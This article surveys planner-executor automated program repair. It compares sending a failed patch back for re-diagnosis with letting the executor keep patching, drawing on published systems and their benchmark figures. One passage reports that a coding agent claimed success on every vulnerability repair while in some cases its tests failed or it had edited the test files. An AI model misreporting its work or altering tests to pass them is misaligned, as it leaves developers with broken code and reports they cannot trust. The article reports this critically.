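# After a failed fix: re-diagnosis or local patching in planner-executor bug repair

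## How a planner-executor repair loop works and where it forks

Automated program repair uses software to correct faults in other software. A repair system takes a faulty program and evidence of the fault, usually a failing test, and produces a patch, which is a change to the source code. *On the Effectiveness of Code Representation in Deep Learning-Based Automated Patch Correctness* (2026) divides the standard workflow into fault localization (finding the files, functions or lines that must change), patch generation, and patch validation, in which the system runs the available tests and discards candidate patches that fail. Early tools generated candidates from templates or by mutating the code. Large language models now do much of this work. *A Survey of LLM-based Automated Program Repair* (Yang, Cai and colleagues, 2025) reviews 63 systems built on them that appeared between January 2022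 and June 2025.

Some repair systems use a planner to find the cause of the bug and specify what should change, and an executor to turn those instructions into code edits. The planner and executor may be separate agents (language models that can call tools to search files, edit them and run commands) or two stages of a single agent's work. If the edited program still fails its test, the mistake may be in the edit or in the planner's diagnosis, so the system needs a rule for what to do next.

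### One round, from bug report to verdict

A bug report describes a symptom. *Improving Repair Agents with Cause-Chain Diagnoses* (Smytzek, Eberlein et al., 2026) points out that the report may or may not hint at the cause, so a repair agent has to reconstruct how the program fails before it can fix anything. A failing test makes the symptom repeatable. If a developer hasn't already written one, the system has to write its own from the report. The planner then reads code, runs the test, perhaps adds print statements, and settles on a diagnosis, which is a stated hypothesis about what causes the failure and where.

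Knowing only the location of a bug does not help an executor much. Smytzek and colleagues give the example of a small function that should return the middle one of three numbers. A statistical ranking rates one line as the most suspicious, but a passing test executes that line too. The failing run differs in that it reaches the line with y smaller than x, which makes returning y wrong. An executor that received only the line number would still have to discover that condition.

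This investigation can take up most of a run. *PAUSE* (Patel, Tan and colleagues, 2026) analysed 500 recorded runs of Qwen3-coder on a repair benchmark. In the 476 runs that edited source code, the first edit came at a median of 60% of the way through the run's actions, after reading files, reproducing the bug and testing. The PAUSE system, which also uses the names Planner and Executor, has its Planner write a plan at that point. The plan covers the probable cause of the bug, which code should change, and how to repair it and why that repair should work.

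The executor makes the edit, and the system runs the test gate, meaning the tests that must pass for the loop to end. *Root-Cause-Driven Automated Vulnerability Repair* (Wang, Basque and colleagues, 2026) describes Kumushi, a system that repairs security bugs in C and C++ programs. To pass Kumushi's gate, the patched program must compile, no longer crash on the input that exposed the bug, and pass the project's existing tests. The last check catches regressions, which are tests that passed before the patch and fail after it. One cycle of patching and testing is called a round.

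The loop should use the gate's result to determine whether a fix worked, because an agent's own report of success is unreliable. In *A Systematic Study of LLM-Based Architectures for Automated Patching* (Xu, Sheng and colleagues, 2026), Claude Code, a general-purpose coding agent, tried to repair 19 Java vulnerabilities and reported success on all of them. When the researchers ran the full test suites, they found three cases in which the patched program failed its tests or the agent had modified the test files.

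### What the planner passes on and what stays behind

*TraceCoder* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that repairs code written by language models, with an unusually clean split between planner and executor. One agent inserts print statements into the faulty program to record what happens as it runs. The Analysis Agent, the planner, reads these traces and a record of every earlier failed attempt, then writes a step-by-step repair plan. The Repair Agent, the executor, receives the problem description, the faulty code, the test failures and the plan, but not the traces or the record of failed attempts. Its prompt tells it to evaluate the plan before applying it, but it must do so without the observations the plan is based on. It also doesn't see the hypotheses the planner considered and dropped, unless the planner included them in the plan.

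The hand-off is this narrow partly because a language model can attend to only so much text, and a long investigation produces a lot of it. *MarkovSim* (2026), which runs computer simulations and does not repair bugs, narrows the hand-off almost as far as possible. Its executing agent sees only the written plan, without the planning agent's internal reasoning or even the original problem specification, so each step of the plan has to be self-contained.

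Yan (2025), in *Don't Build Multi-Agents*, thinks this is usually a mistake. He advises sharing full traces of an agent's work, because actions carry implicit decisions that a short message leaves out. One of his examples is close to bug repair. In 2024, many coding tools had a large model describe an edit in prose and a small model rewrite the file accordingly, and the small model often misread the instructions because of the slightest ambiguity. By mid-2025, Yan reports, a single model more often decided on the edit and made it in one action. The example shows that a round can fail even when the diagnosis is good.

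In some repair systems, the executor has access to the evidence behind the diagnosis. In PAUSE, the executor investigates the bug and keeps its whole conversation and workspace, while the planner has no tools and works from a transcript. The multi-agent design that Xu and colleagues tested has separate agents for root cause, repair strategy and patch, but most of them read and extend one shared message history. Whether an executor can question the diagnosis therefore depends on the design. If it receives only the plan, then after a failed test it has the code, the test output and a diagnosis whose supporting evidence it cannot inspect.

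### What it means for a patch to pass

A patch is plausible if it passes the test gate and correct if it restores the intended behaviour, which passing the gate alone does not establish. *ComPass* (2026) requires a correct patch to be semantically equivalent to the fix the developer intended, and calls plausible patches that fall short of this "overfitting". A plausible patch can be wrong because no test suite covers everything a program might do. One way to expose such patches is to run held-out tests, which the repair system could neither see nor run while it worked.

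Older repair tools often produced overfitting patches, which pass the tests but are not correct. *Automated Patch Assessment for Program Repair at Scale* (2019) cites one study in which 73% to 81% of the patches generated for two sets of C programs were overfitting, and another in which the rate for three repair techniques ranged from 92% to 98%. Those figures predate repair with large language models and are weak evidence of today's rates, but the distinction between passing the tests and being correct still applies.

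Fixes also differ in where they change the program. A root-cause fix changes it at the point where it first goes wrong. A symptom fix removes the observed failure but leaves its cause in place. A typical example is a guard at the crashing line when the bad value came from elsewhere. Wang and colleagues had three raters label each of 305 plausible patches from Kumushi and from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and the majority label was "symptom fix" for 57 of them, or about 19%. Their standard for "plausible" was stricter than usual, because a patch had to pass the ordinary checks and also withstand the crashing inputs that an automated generator had found in 12 hours of mutating the original crashing input.

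The two distinctions overlap but are not the same. An edit in the right place can still be wrong, and a symptom fix can produce the right output for every input that anyone thinks to test. Comparing a patch with the developer's own does not settle whether it fixes the root cause, because developers often patch symptoms too, as Wang and colleagues note. The main concern with long repair loops is drift, a rise over successive rounds in the share of plausible patches that are symptom fixes.

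Much of the evidence on repair systems comes from two benchmarks, Defects4J and SWE-bench. Defects4J is a collection of real bugs from large Java projects. *LLM-based Agents for Automated Bug Fixing* (Meng, Ma and colleagues, 2024) describes SWE-bench as 2,294 tasks drawn from GitHub issues in 12 popular Python repositories, with unit tests to check each patch. Researchers often use one of its subsets, the 300-task Lite or the 500-task, human-annotated Verified.

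### An invented example

In this invented example, a program reads a file of payments, one amount per line, and reports the monthly total. Its file reader splits the text at every newline character and throws away the last piece. This works when the file ends in a newline, because the last piece is then empty. When the final newline is missing, the last piece is a real row, and the reader drops it. The test file has three rows of 100 and no final newline, so the program returns 200 instead of the expected 300.

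The planner reads the function that computes the total and concludes that its summing loop stops one row early. This diagnosis is wrong, though reasonable given the symptom. The executor rewrites the loop, the system runs the test again, and the total is still 200.

Suppose the executor keeps patching. It still has the instruction that the fault is in the total, and the test output shows that the total is short by exactly one row's amount. So it writes a special case that separately adds the amount on the last line when the file has no final newline. The total is now 300 and the test passes. A second function, which counts the rows, uses the same reader and still returns 2, but no test covers it. The special case also creates a new fault. If a developer later fixes the reader, the last amount will be added twice and the total will be 400.

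Suppose instead that the failure goes back to the planner. Rewriting the loop changed nothing, so the planner inspects what the loop receives. It prints the rows, finds two where there should be three, and traces the missing row to the reader. The executor undoes the first edit and changes the reader to keep the last piece whenever it is not empty.

| State of the program | Monthly total (the test expects 300) | Row count (should be 3; no test) |
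|---|---|---|
| Before any patch | 200 | 2 |
| After the edit to the summing loop | 200 | 2 |
| After the special case in the total | 300 | 2 |
| After the repair of the reader | 300 | 3 |

The last two versions both pass the gate, so both patches are plausible, but only the change to the reader is a root-cause fix. Held-out tests would distinguish the two patches if at least one test counted rows. More tests of the monthly total wouldn't help, because the special case gets the total right whether or not the file ends with a newline.

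In this story, the first diagnosis was wrong. If the loop had in fact stopped a row early and the executor had only mistyped the new bound, one more edit would have fixed the bug and a second investigation would have been unnecessary. The test output after the first failure could be "expected 300, got 200" in both cases.

### The options after a failure

The routing rule decides which stage receives a failed patch. Some designs, including TraceCoder, send every failed patch to re-diagnosis, a new root-cause analysis that uses the failure as added evidence. After a failed attempt, TraceCoder stores the plan, the resulting code, the error and the number of tests passed, and inserts new print statements. Its Analysis Agent then works out why the earlier plan failed before writing another.

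Local patching is the other extreme. The executor keeps the original diagnosis and continues editing, guided by test output. The fixed workflow that Xu and colleagues describe is close to this. The system adds the failed patch and its logs to the prompt and calls the model again, with no step for considering a different strategy.

A third option is to choose the next step based on the kind of failure. The multi-agent design in the same study does this with a Reflection Agent, which checks whether a failed patch missed the root cause, opened a new vulnerable path or broke intended behaviour, then sends feedback to earlier stages. Finally, the system can discard the conversation and the failed patches and start again from the bug report.

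Real systems mix re-diagnosis and local patching. TraceCoder's loop is built for re-diagnosis, but its executor may do a little local patching on its own, such as correcting a variable name or adjusting a boundary condition, as long as the change does not contradict the plan. In *Reusing Past Repairs Through Hierarchical Trajectory Abstraction for Coding Agents* (2026), the agent revises its patch after a failed check, and the failure may also force it to revisit earlier decisions. Systems also differ in who decides the next step. In all the procedural pipelines in the survey by Yang and colleagues, people script it, while in the agentic systems the language model decides it as it goes.

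With a single agent, there may be no hand-off to route. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (Bui, 2026) documents OpenDev, a coding agent that builds all its agents from one class and varies only their prompts and the tools they may use. Its planning mode is just a mode with read-only tools. RepairAgent, one of the systems that Smytzek and colleagues tested, is a single model that moves between understanding the bug, gathering information and trying fixes, and it states and revises explicit hypotheses as it works. In the single-agent design of Xu and colleagues, a failed test enters the agent's context as another observation, and the agent continues.

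A single agent that both plans and executes re-diagnoses if it returns to the failing run and looks again for the cause. If it adjusts the same lines until the test passes, it is patching locally, even though the same model made the original diagnosis and still has all the evidence. With two agents, a system can return the failure to its planner and still not re-diagnose, because the planner may only reword its old diagnosis. A routing rule therefore has to specify which conclusions can be revised after a failure, as well as which agent acts next.

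## The case for sending every failed patch back to diagnosis

The strictest routing rule reopens the diagnosis after every failed patch. Its defenders treat debugging as experimental science, in which a diagnosis is a hypothesis, a patch tests it, and a failed test is a result the hypothesis did not predict. They conclude that the result should go back to the planner, which has the diagnosis and the evidence for it.

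### A patch as an experiment

The argument goes back to Zeller's textbook chapter *Scientific Debugging*, which applies the scientific method to program failures. A programmer observes a failure, forms a hypothesis about its cause, derives a prediction and tests it. The programmer refines the hypothesis if the prediction holds and must replace it otherwise. Zeller reserves the word "diagnosis" for a hypothesis that has come through this process. Such a diagnosis explains what the programmer has observed so far and predicts what comes next, including that the failure will disappear after the fix.

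His example is a small program that should sort the numbers a user types after its name. When the user types 11 and 14, it prints 0 and 11. Zeller first supposes that the sorting function corrupts the data. If so, the data should still be correct when the function starts. Using a debugger (a tool that pauses a running program so that the user can inspect it), he finds that the function has already received three numbers, 11, 14 and 0, and a size of 3. He rejects the hypothesis and forms a new one, that the wrong size causes the failure. He sets the size to 2 in the paused program, and the output is correct. He edits the source code only after this test, at the point where the caller passes the size, and treats the edit as another experiment.

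A programmer who stayed with the first suspicion could also have made the failure go away. Lecture slides from Saarland University show a change to the same program that shortens the loop inside the sorting function by one step, and label it "ignorant surgery". The caller would still pass the wrong size. According to the slides, a programmer must understand how a fix will break the chain from the defect to the failure before applying it.

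An executor that has only the plan can't do any of this well, because it lacks the evidence behind the diagnosis. Xu and colleagues similarly justify a separate root-cause agent by saying that it stops the system from writing patches based on incomplete evidence. If failures return only to the executor, the system loses that protection after the first round.

The analogy is weaker for patches than for Zeller's debugger experiments. Little else can go wrong when one variable is set to 2, but a patch can fail because the executor carried out a sound diagnosis badly. *DebugHarness* (2026) describes a repair agent that prevents some of these failures by using a fixed algorithm to correct formatting errors in a patch before testing it. This also avoids expensive extra calls to the model. Compiler errors, crash reports and test failures still go back to the agent, which has to re-evaluate its assumptions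 and refine its hypothesis before it patches again.

Zeller, too, allows ten minutes of informal debugging before requiring the full procedure, because simple bugs don't need it and it is hard to tell in advance which bugs are simple.

### Who decides to reopen the diagnosis

*Explainable Automated Debugging via Large Language Model-driven Scientific Debugging* (Kang, Yoo and colleagues, 2023) describes AutoSD, an early attempt to have a language model follow Zeller's method. The model writes a hypothesis, a prediction and an experiment, and the system runs the experiment, which may be a debugger command or a trial edit followed by the failing test. The model then classifies the hypothesis as supported, rejected or undecided. Trial edits are therefore literally experiments, though in AutoSD they all come before the model writes its actual patch.

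The agent in *RepairAgent* (Bouzenia, Devanbu and Pradel, 2024) has a different set of tools in each of its three states. It starts in "Understand the bug", where it studies the failing tests and the code. Once it states a hypothesis, it moves to "Collect information to fix the bug" and looks for code that could go into a repair. When it calls the tool `write_fix`, it enters "Try to fix the bug". The tool applies the patch, runs the tests and undoes the edit if they fail, so the next attempt starts from the unpatched code.

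Two tools lead back to earlier states. With `discard_hypothesis`, the agent drops its current hypothesis and returns to "Understand the bug". With `collect_more_information`, it goes back only to the middle state. After a failed test, the model chooses whether to use either tool, and it can keep patching under the same hypothesis until it reaches the step limit, which is 40 by default. The `write_fix` tool also does some local patching. Because some attempts are almost correct, it prompts the model for up to 30 variants of each proposed fix and tests them.

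With that freedom, the agent called `write_fix` more than any other tool, on average 6 times for bugs it fixed correctly and 17 times for the rest. Those averages don't show how often it discarded a hypothesis between attempts, so the 17 attempts could have been based on one diagnosis or several.

Bouzenia and colleagues also ran the agent without its states on 100 bugs. Correct fixes fell from 21 to 14, and the cost nearly doubled, from $16 to $31. In many cases the agent proposed a fix, often a wrong one, before collecting any information. This is good evidence for investigating before the first patch, but weaker evidence for investigating again after a failure, because the researchers removed all the guidance, not just the return to diagnosis.

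RepairAgent's overall result is also inconclusive. It correctly fixed 164 Defects4J bugs, compared with 162 for ChatRepair, an earlier, simpler system that adds each test failure to the next prompt. RepairAgent did better on bugs that need changes to several lines of one file (46 against 29) and worse on single-line bugs (115 against 133). The comparison is uneven because RepairAgent attempted 835 bugs and ChatRepair 337.

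*InspectCoder* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) sends failed patches back to diagnosis by rule, rather than letting the model choose. Its planner, the Program Inspector, investigates with a debugger. If a patch fails, the executor, called the Patch Coder, returns the first failing test, the patched code and the error messages to the Program Inspector for a new investigation. The loop ends when all the tests pass or after a maximum number of patches, which was five in the experiments. In *EviRepair* (2026), by contrast, once a diagnosis has passed review, a failed patch leads to a new patch and never to a new diagnosis.

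RepairAgent undoes a failed edit, while InspectCoder's planner receives the program with the edit still in it. InspectCoder's planner can therefore build on a partly successful patch, but if the patch was misguided, it also has to work out which faults the patch introduced.

The Program Inspector can also reject a hypothesis before anyone writes a patch. In one session, a test failed because an empty table came out without its two columns. The Inspector paused the program, added the column names to the table and let the program continue, but the test still failed. The Inspector then restarted the program, looked at the table the test expected and found that the column types mattered too. It did all this without changing the source file. This is close to Zeller's debugger experiment, and it takes less work than discovering the same mistake through a failed patch.

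### What a failed patch can tell the planner

A planner that receives a failed patch also needs a record of what it has already ruled out. Zeller recommends a written log of hypotheses, experiments and conclusions, because programmers who rely on memory lose track. Agents seem to lose track too. When Bouzenia and colleagues let RepairAgent keep new information for only one step, its correct fixes on the 100 bugs dropped from 21 to 6, and it began repeating commands. The executor may be better off without that history. Kang and colleagues delete rejected hypotheses from AutoSD's prompt before it writes the patch, because this improved its repairs.

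The failure itself may contain little information. In the payments example, the edit to the summing loop left the test output unchanged. *PRACREPAIR* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of the same name that tries to learn more from each failed patch.

PracRepair starts by running the failing tests and recording what happens inside the faulty function: which statements run, what values the variables take and which way each branch goes. A full record of this kind, called a trace, can overwhelm a model, so the model retrieves pieces of it as it needs them, along with relevant code. It asks one question at a time:

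- "What" questions establish facts about the failing run, such as the value of a variable at a suspicious line.
- "Why" questions connect an abnormal value to the logic that produced it.
- "How" questions ask what change to the logic would restore the intended behaviour.

The system saves each answer with its evidence and its implication for the repair. Questioning stops when the model has nothing more to ask or after ten rounds, though the average was no more than five. The model then writes a repair hypothesis with fields for the faulty behaviour, the supporting evidence, the suspected root cause and the suggested modification. A separate prompt turns the hypothesis into a patch.

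If the patch fails, PracRepair first classifies the failure as one of four types: the patched program does not compile, it crashes or runs out of time during the tests, the original test still fails, or the original test passes but the patch causes a regression. All four, even a compile failure, lead back to the questioning stage of diagnosis, and the classification only suggests where the next questions should start.

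The system then gives the model diagnostics, a code diff and a trace diff. The diagnostics are the error messages and the names of the tests that now fail, and the code diff lists what the patch changed. To produce the trace diff, PracRepair runs the same failing tests on the original and patched programs, lines up the two traces, and extracts the branches that now go the other way, the statements that have started or stopped running, and the values that differ. In the payments example, a trace diff after the edit to the summing loop would have shown that the program was still adding the same two amounts, which is a reason to look at where the amounts come from.

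Cheng and colleagues illustrate the process with Compress-21, a bug in a Java compression library. A function is meant to pack single bits into a byte and write the byte out when it is full. Its counter, `shift`, starts at 7 and drops by one after each bit. The function writes the byte when `shift` reaches 0, after seven bits instead of eight, and the test stops with the error "Unknown property 128".

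In a comparison run outside PracRepair's loop, a model given only the code and the bug information tried to fix the number in the error message. Just before the write, it masked `cache` to its lowest eight bits with `cache & 0xFF`. The test failed with the same error.

With the trace and the diagnostic questions, the model found the premature write and changed the condition from `shift == 0` to `shift < 0`. This removed the original error, but a new one appeared, "Badly terminated header". The trace diff showed that another write, which handles any bits left over after the loop, no longer fitted the new condition. The model changed that write's condition to `length > 0 && shift < 7`, and all the tests passed.

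The example is good evidence for the trace diff but weaker evidence for returning failures to the planner. PracRepair's first hypothesis was already right about the premature write, and the second round only extended the repair to the end of the function. An executor with the same trace diff might have made that extension under the original diagnosis. The masking patch did miss the cause, but it came from the separate comparison, so the example doesn't show a second diagnosis correcting a wrong first one.

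### What the repair counts support

Cheng and colleagues tested the parts of PracRepair on 391 Defects4J bugs with GPT-3.5. They also varied the number of refinement rounds after the first patch.

| Version of PracRepair | Correct fixes out of 391 bugs |
|---|---|
| Direct prompting, with no diagnosis or refinement | 84 |
| Refinement only | 105 |
| Refinement and diagnosis, without the prepared code context and traces | 115 |
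| Full system, no refinement rounds | 89 |
| Full system, one refinement round | 107 |
| Full system, two refinement rounds | 119 |
| Full system, three refinement rounds | 139 |

The comparison that most favours re-diagnosis is between the full system's first patch and direct prompting. Traces and questions before the first patch brought only 5 more correct fixes (89 against 84), a gap that may be chance because the model's answers vary randomly. Refinement without diagnosis brought 21 more, and refinement with diagnosis brought 55 more. This is roughly what we would expect if diagnosis becomes much more useful once there are failed patches to learn from. However, the gains stopped after three refinement rounds, and 83% of the full system's plausible patches were correct, compared with 93% for refinement only.

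However, each refinement round gives the model another attempt, new test output, a trace diff and a new diagnosis all at once. Cheng and colleagues did not test a version that keeps the first diagnosis and continues patching with the same feedback, so the 50 extra fixes from three refinement rounds over none are closer to an upper limit on the value of re-diagnosis than to an estimate of it. Re-diagnosis would account for 9 of those fixes if such a version had reached 130 in total, and for 39 if it had reached 100.

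The quality of the investigation also seems to matter a great deal. When the researchers replaced the questions with a single pass of step-by-step reasoning over the code, the failure and the traces, the system fixed 107 bugs, about as many as refinement fixed with no diagnosis stage. It fixed 121 when the model could use the retrieval tools but did not follow the question scheme, and 120 when it had the questions but not the traces. A system that sends every failure back to a planner may gain very little if the planner only reasons over the same material again.

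InspectCoder's results have a similar gap. Every version tested sent failures back to the planner, so none of the figures measures the value of doing so. In the main test, InspectCoder resolved 67.9% of 607 faulty functions written by a language model, against 64.6% for the best competing method, which records variable values throughout the program. On 151 harder problems from programming contests, it resolved 19 and that method resolved 12. Wang, Zhang and colleagues also tested InspectCoder on the 607 functions without some of the planner's debugging abilities. The rate fell to 61.1% when the planner could not examine paused programs, to 63.9% when it could not change values in them, and to 58.9% when a language model imitated the debugger.

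Some of InspectCoder's advantage existed before any patch had failed, since its first patches alone resolved more bugs than AutoSD did in five attempts. A much simpler baseline, which wrote up to five patches from the test errors without analyzing the running program, resolved only 8.7% of the 607 functions. That low rate is weaker evidence against local patching than it appears, because the baseline had no diagnosis to work from, whereas an executor that patches locally has at least the planner's first diagnosis.

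The models in all these experiments are old. Cheng and colleagues got 162 correct fixes on the same 391 bugs with GPT-4o, but they ran the ablation only with GPT-3.5. InspectCoder's main results come from Qwen2.5-Max on short functions, not whole repositories. A newer model may get the first diagnosis right more often, leaving less for re-diagnosis to correct, or it may make better use of a trace diff. None of the experiments directly compares a second diagnosis with the first.

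PracRepair also received the exact location of each fault in its main experiments. Without the locations, its correct fixes fell from 139 to 105. RepairAgent normally gets them too, and when Bouzenia and colleagues replaced them with the output of a fault localization tool, it fixed 16 of the 100 bugs, down from 21. Supplying the location prevents a planner from placing the fault in the wrong part of the program, which is the kind of mistake a second diagnosis should be most useful for correcting. In the payments example, the location would have ruled out the summing loop before the first patch.

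## The case for letting the executor keep patching

If the planner's diagnosis was right, a failed patch is no reason to repeat it. The executor may have left out an import, written code that does not compile, or missed a case that the plan implied. The argument for local patching is that many failures are slips of this kind, and that the easiest way to fix them is to show the executor the error and let it try again. A failed patch may also contain work worth keeping, and a second diagnosis takes time and can replace a correct explanation with a wrong one.

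### Good instructions, failed edits

Some of the best evidence that executors fail even with good instructions comes from Meta. *Agentic Program Repair from Test Failures at Scale* (Maddila, Tait and colleagues, 2025) describes Meta's Engineering Agent, which tries to repair code after a test fails. The main agent, the orchestrator, investigates the failure and decides what to change. It then sends a plain-language instruction to a second model, the patcher, which writes the edit.

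The researchers tested the patcher separately on 210 tasks built from fixes that had made a failing test pass. For each task, a language model turned the working fix into written instructions. The patcher was given the instructions and the file to change, and had one attempt with no feedback. Meta's own 70-billion-parameter model made the failing test pass in 51% of tasks when the instructions were detailed and in 43% when they were general. About half the attempts failed even though the instructions came from a working fix.

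Some of those failures came from the edit format rather than from misunderstanding the bug. A larger model, Llama-405B, succeeded in 30% of tasks when it had to write its edits in the standard format for code changes, which requires line numbers. With the same detailed instructions, it succeeded in 53% when it could quote the old text and give its replacement. A planner that looked for a new cause of the bug after the extra failures would have wasted its time.

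The test probably overstates how often executors make mistakes in ordinary repair. A third of the tasks needed changes of more than 40 lines, and the model-written instructions may have left out something important. The models are also old. Newer ones probably make fewer editing mistakes, so bad diagnoses would account for a larger share of their failures.

### Returning the error to the model that wrote the patch

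ChatRepair, the simpler system that came close to RepairAgent's total on Defects4J, is the best-known early example of learning from failed patches in this way. *Keep the Conversation Going* (Xia and Zhang, 2023) introduced it when repair systems based on language models usually generated many patches from the same starting prompt. The model could not see its earlier attempts, so it often repeated patches that had already failed.

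ChatRepair gives the model the faulty function, the name of the failing test, the line where the test failed and the error message. If the model's patch fails, ChatRepair adds the new test failure or compiler error to the same conversation and asks for another patch. It repeats this until a patch passes or the conversation reaches its maximum length. Once a patch passes, ChatRepair asks for alternatives, because a patch that passes the tests may still be incorrect.

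One of Xia and Zhang's examples shows why the error message can be enough. A function that prints program text writes the null character as `\0`, but the test expects `\000`. A model would be unlikely to guess the three zeros from the function alone, since nothing else in it has that form. The failing test contains the exact string the fix needs, so a longer investigation would add little.

ChatRepair's 162 correct fixes cost an average of $0.42 each. On the two versions of Defects4J that Xia and Zhang used, it fixed 15 and 17 more bugs than the best earlier system. Those gains also reflect a newer model and a better starting prompt, so they don't measure the value of feedback alone. The PracRepair experiments came closer to measuring it, and refinement without diagnosis beat direct prompting in them. ChatRepair also received the faulty function in advance and had no planner. Its results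 show that a model can make progress from test output alone, but not whether to keep a planner's diagnosis after a failed fix.

At Meta, Maddila and colleagues measured the effect of feedback on the whole Engineering Agent. Their benchmark contains 123 real test failures from two very large code repositories, in 15 programming languages. Engineers had already fixed each failure by changing the source code rather than the test. The researchers ran the agent with and without feedback from tests and static analysis, which checks code for errors without running it.

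| Feedback during the run | Solved in a single run | Solved in at least one of five runs | Steps per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.5% | 46.3% | 6.8 |
| Static analysis | 34.1% | 49.0% | 8.4 |
| Test results | 43.9% | 61.0% | 12.2 |
| Both | 42.3% | 58.5% | 11.8 |

Test results raised the number of problems solved in a single run from 35 to 54. Static analysis, which is suited to catching simple slips, added only 7. Most of the improvement therefore came from information the agent could get only by running the program.

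Feedback also took fewer steps than starting over. Five independent runs without feedback solved 46.3% of the problems, slightly more than one run with test results, but they took about 34 steps in total, compared with about 12 for the single run. The researchers still had to run the tests to find out which of the five had succeeded.

These figures are often a poor fit for the argument for letting the executor keep patching, because the Engineering Agent returns test results to its orchestrator. The orchestrator has the full history of its investigation and can look for another cause, while the patcher gets a new instruction and a summary of that history. The rise from 28.5% to 43.9% therefore shows that test feedback helps a system whose planner receives it, which supports re-diagnosis at least as well as local patching. Maddila and colleagues do not separate the runs in which the orchestrator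 changed its explanation of the bug from those in which it only corrected an edit.

The benchmark also counts a problem as solved if the originally failing tests pass, and the agent could run those same tests while it worked. The solve rate is therefore a rate of plausible patches, which may not be correct. In three months of use at Meta, the agent published 1,589 fixes, and engineers merged 405 (25.5%). The merge rate isn't a rate of correct patches either, because about a fifth of the fixes never received a review, and in a sample of 100 comments, 47 concerned tests that someone had already fixed or that failed only intermittently.

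### Keeping a partly right patch

Nineteen of the 100 comments concerned patches that were partly right. Some engineers used them to find the right file and then wrote the rest of the fix themselves. One reviewer thought a patch was on the right track but that the cases it changed needed separate analysis, and offered to finish the fix. An automated executor could in principle also build on a partly right patch, but not if the system discards every patch that fails.

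*PatchPilot* (Li, Tang et al., 2025) makes this a stage of the repair process. The system first writes a script to reproduce the bug, then searches for the lines responsible. Next, it writes four repair plans and turns each into a patch. It checks every edit for syntax and style errors and redoes any that fail, so it can correct simple slips without abandoning the plan.

PatchPilot next tests the four patches with the reproduction script and existing project tests. If none passes everything, it ranks them by their results and begins refinement. The best patch and its failures go back to the generation stage, which writes four new plans and four new patches aimed at the tests that still fail. The process can produce up to 12 patches in all.

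A bug in Django, a Python framework for building websites, shows what refinement can fix. Django creates a method that returns the readable label for a field with a fixed set of choices. If a programmer extended a class and changed the choices, Django kept using the parent's method and could not label the new choices correctly. PatchPilot found that the bug came from an earlier code change, which made Django skip creating the method if the class already had one, even an inherited one.

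PatchPilot's best first patch reversed the change. It fixed the reported bug but caused a regression in an existing test. The system then gave the model the patch, the test's code and its output. The refined version creates the method unless the class itself defines one, so inherited methods no longer prevent this. It passed all the tests and was equivalent to the developers' fix. The first patch was in the right place and had the right general aim, and the failed test supplied the missing condition.

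Li and colleagues ran five versions of the system, all with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on the 300 tasks of SWE-bench Lite to measure what each stage contributed.

| Version of PatchPilot | Issues resolved out of 300 |
|---|---|
| Simple localization and patch generation | 98 (32.7%) |
| PatchPilot's own localization and generation | 116 (38.7%) |
| The same, with patches checked by the reproduction script | 111 (37.0%) |
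| The same, with existing tests added to the checks | 125 (41.67%) |
| Full system, with refinement | 136 (45.33%) |

Checking patches with the reproduction script alone lowered the result slightly, which Li and colleagues attribute to patches that fixed the reported bug but broke something else. Refinement resolved 11 more issues, which they take as support for their claim that improving a partly right patch works better than generating one from scratch.

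Li and colleagues do not state how many patches the version without refinement could generate. If it stopped after one batch of four, the full system had up to eight more attempts, which may explain some of the gain. Chance may also explain some of it. In a separate test with GPT-4o, three runs of PatchPilot on the same 45 issues resolved 30, 32 and 35, a wide spread for so few issues.

This result also does not fully support local patching, because regenerating a patch is different from re-diagnosing the bug. A system can discard an edit and write another based on the same diagnosis, or keep the edit and reconsider the diagnosis, as InspectCoder does when its planner investigates the program with the failed patch still applied. If refinement beats regeneration, that is a reason to keep partial work, but it does not show that the system should keep its original diagnosis.

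PatchPilot keeps the original fault location only while its patches are making progress, and even then refinement includes new plans for the edit. If a whole batch fails to pass any new test, the system uses the test results to search again for the lines responsible.

### What a second diagnosis can cost

The way PatchPilot reopens its search also shows how re-diagnosis can do harm. The system forces the model to name a file, then functions and lines, outside the earlier results. This stops the model from repeating its answer, but it also rules out the original location, even if that location was right. In that case, the next batch of four patches, a third of the total allowance, targets other locations. If that batch also passes no new test, PatchPilot discards the new locations and restores the original ones before searching again.

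A planner with more freedom could confirm its first diagnosis, which would avoid that error but still take time. The investigation before the first edit can take up most of a run, so repeating it in full after each failure could take longer than the patching itself. A planner that has kept its evidence would need less time than that, because it would not have to read every file and reproduce the bug again.

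How much work local patching saves depends on how often the first diagnosis is right. Suppose a new investigation takes four times as much work as another edit. If nine failures in ten are slips that one more edit would correct, trying the edit first clearly saves work. If most failures come from a wrong diagnosis, the extra edit usually only delays the investigation, and it may do worse by making the test pass for the wrong reason.

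### The local-first rule in general agent frameworks

Two frameworks from 2026 turn the preference for small repairs into a general rule for agents. Neither is specific to bug repair.

The stricter rule comes from Wei (2026), in *From Agent Loops to Structured Graphs*, which proposes a design called Graph Harness. A planner divides a task into steps and records which steps depend on which others. That plan stays fixed while the agent carries it out. If a step fails, the system has three ways to recover:

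1. **Retry** repeats the step unchanged, for example after a network timeout.
2. **Local patch** changes the settings of the failed step and leaves the rest of the plan alone.
3. **Replan** replaces the whole plan with a new version.

The system must use them in that order without skipping any. It records whether it has tried a retry and a local patch for each step, and rejects any request to replan until it has tried both on every failed step. Wei's reason is that replanning is the most resource-intensive and least predictable form of recovery. An agent that can replan at any time may do so repeatedly without making progress.

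A "local patch" here is a change to how the agent performs a step, such as the action it takes, not an edit to faulty code. The closest equivalent in a repair system would be to keep the diagnosis and give the executor different instructions for the edit.

Wei offers no experimental results, but outlines an experiment that would compare retry and local patching with and without replanning. The supporting evidence is a survey of 70 open-source agent projects, in which endless recovery loops appeared in three of the four projects built around graphs and in none of the seven built around a fixed set of states. Wei acknowledges that the classification was subjective. Bug fixing appears only as a worked example, where one of two alternative patches fails because of a temporary error and the other succeeds. The tests then pass at the first attempt, so the example doesn't show what to do when a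 patch fails its tests.

The ban on skipping levels would be awkward in bug repair. Even if the test output made it obvious that the planner had blamed the wrong function, the system would have to retry and then patch locally before asking for a new diagnosis. In the payments example, the special case for the last row would have passed the test at the local-patch level, so the system would have recorded a successful recovery and never returned to the planner.

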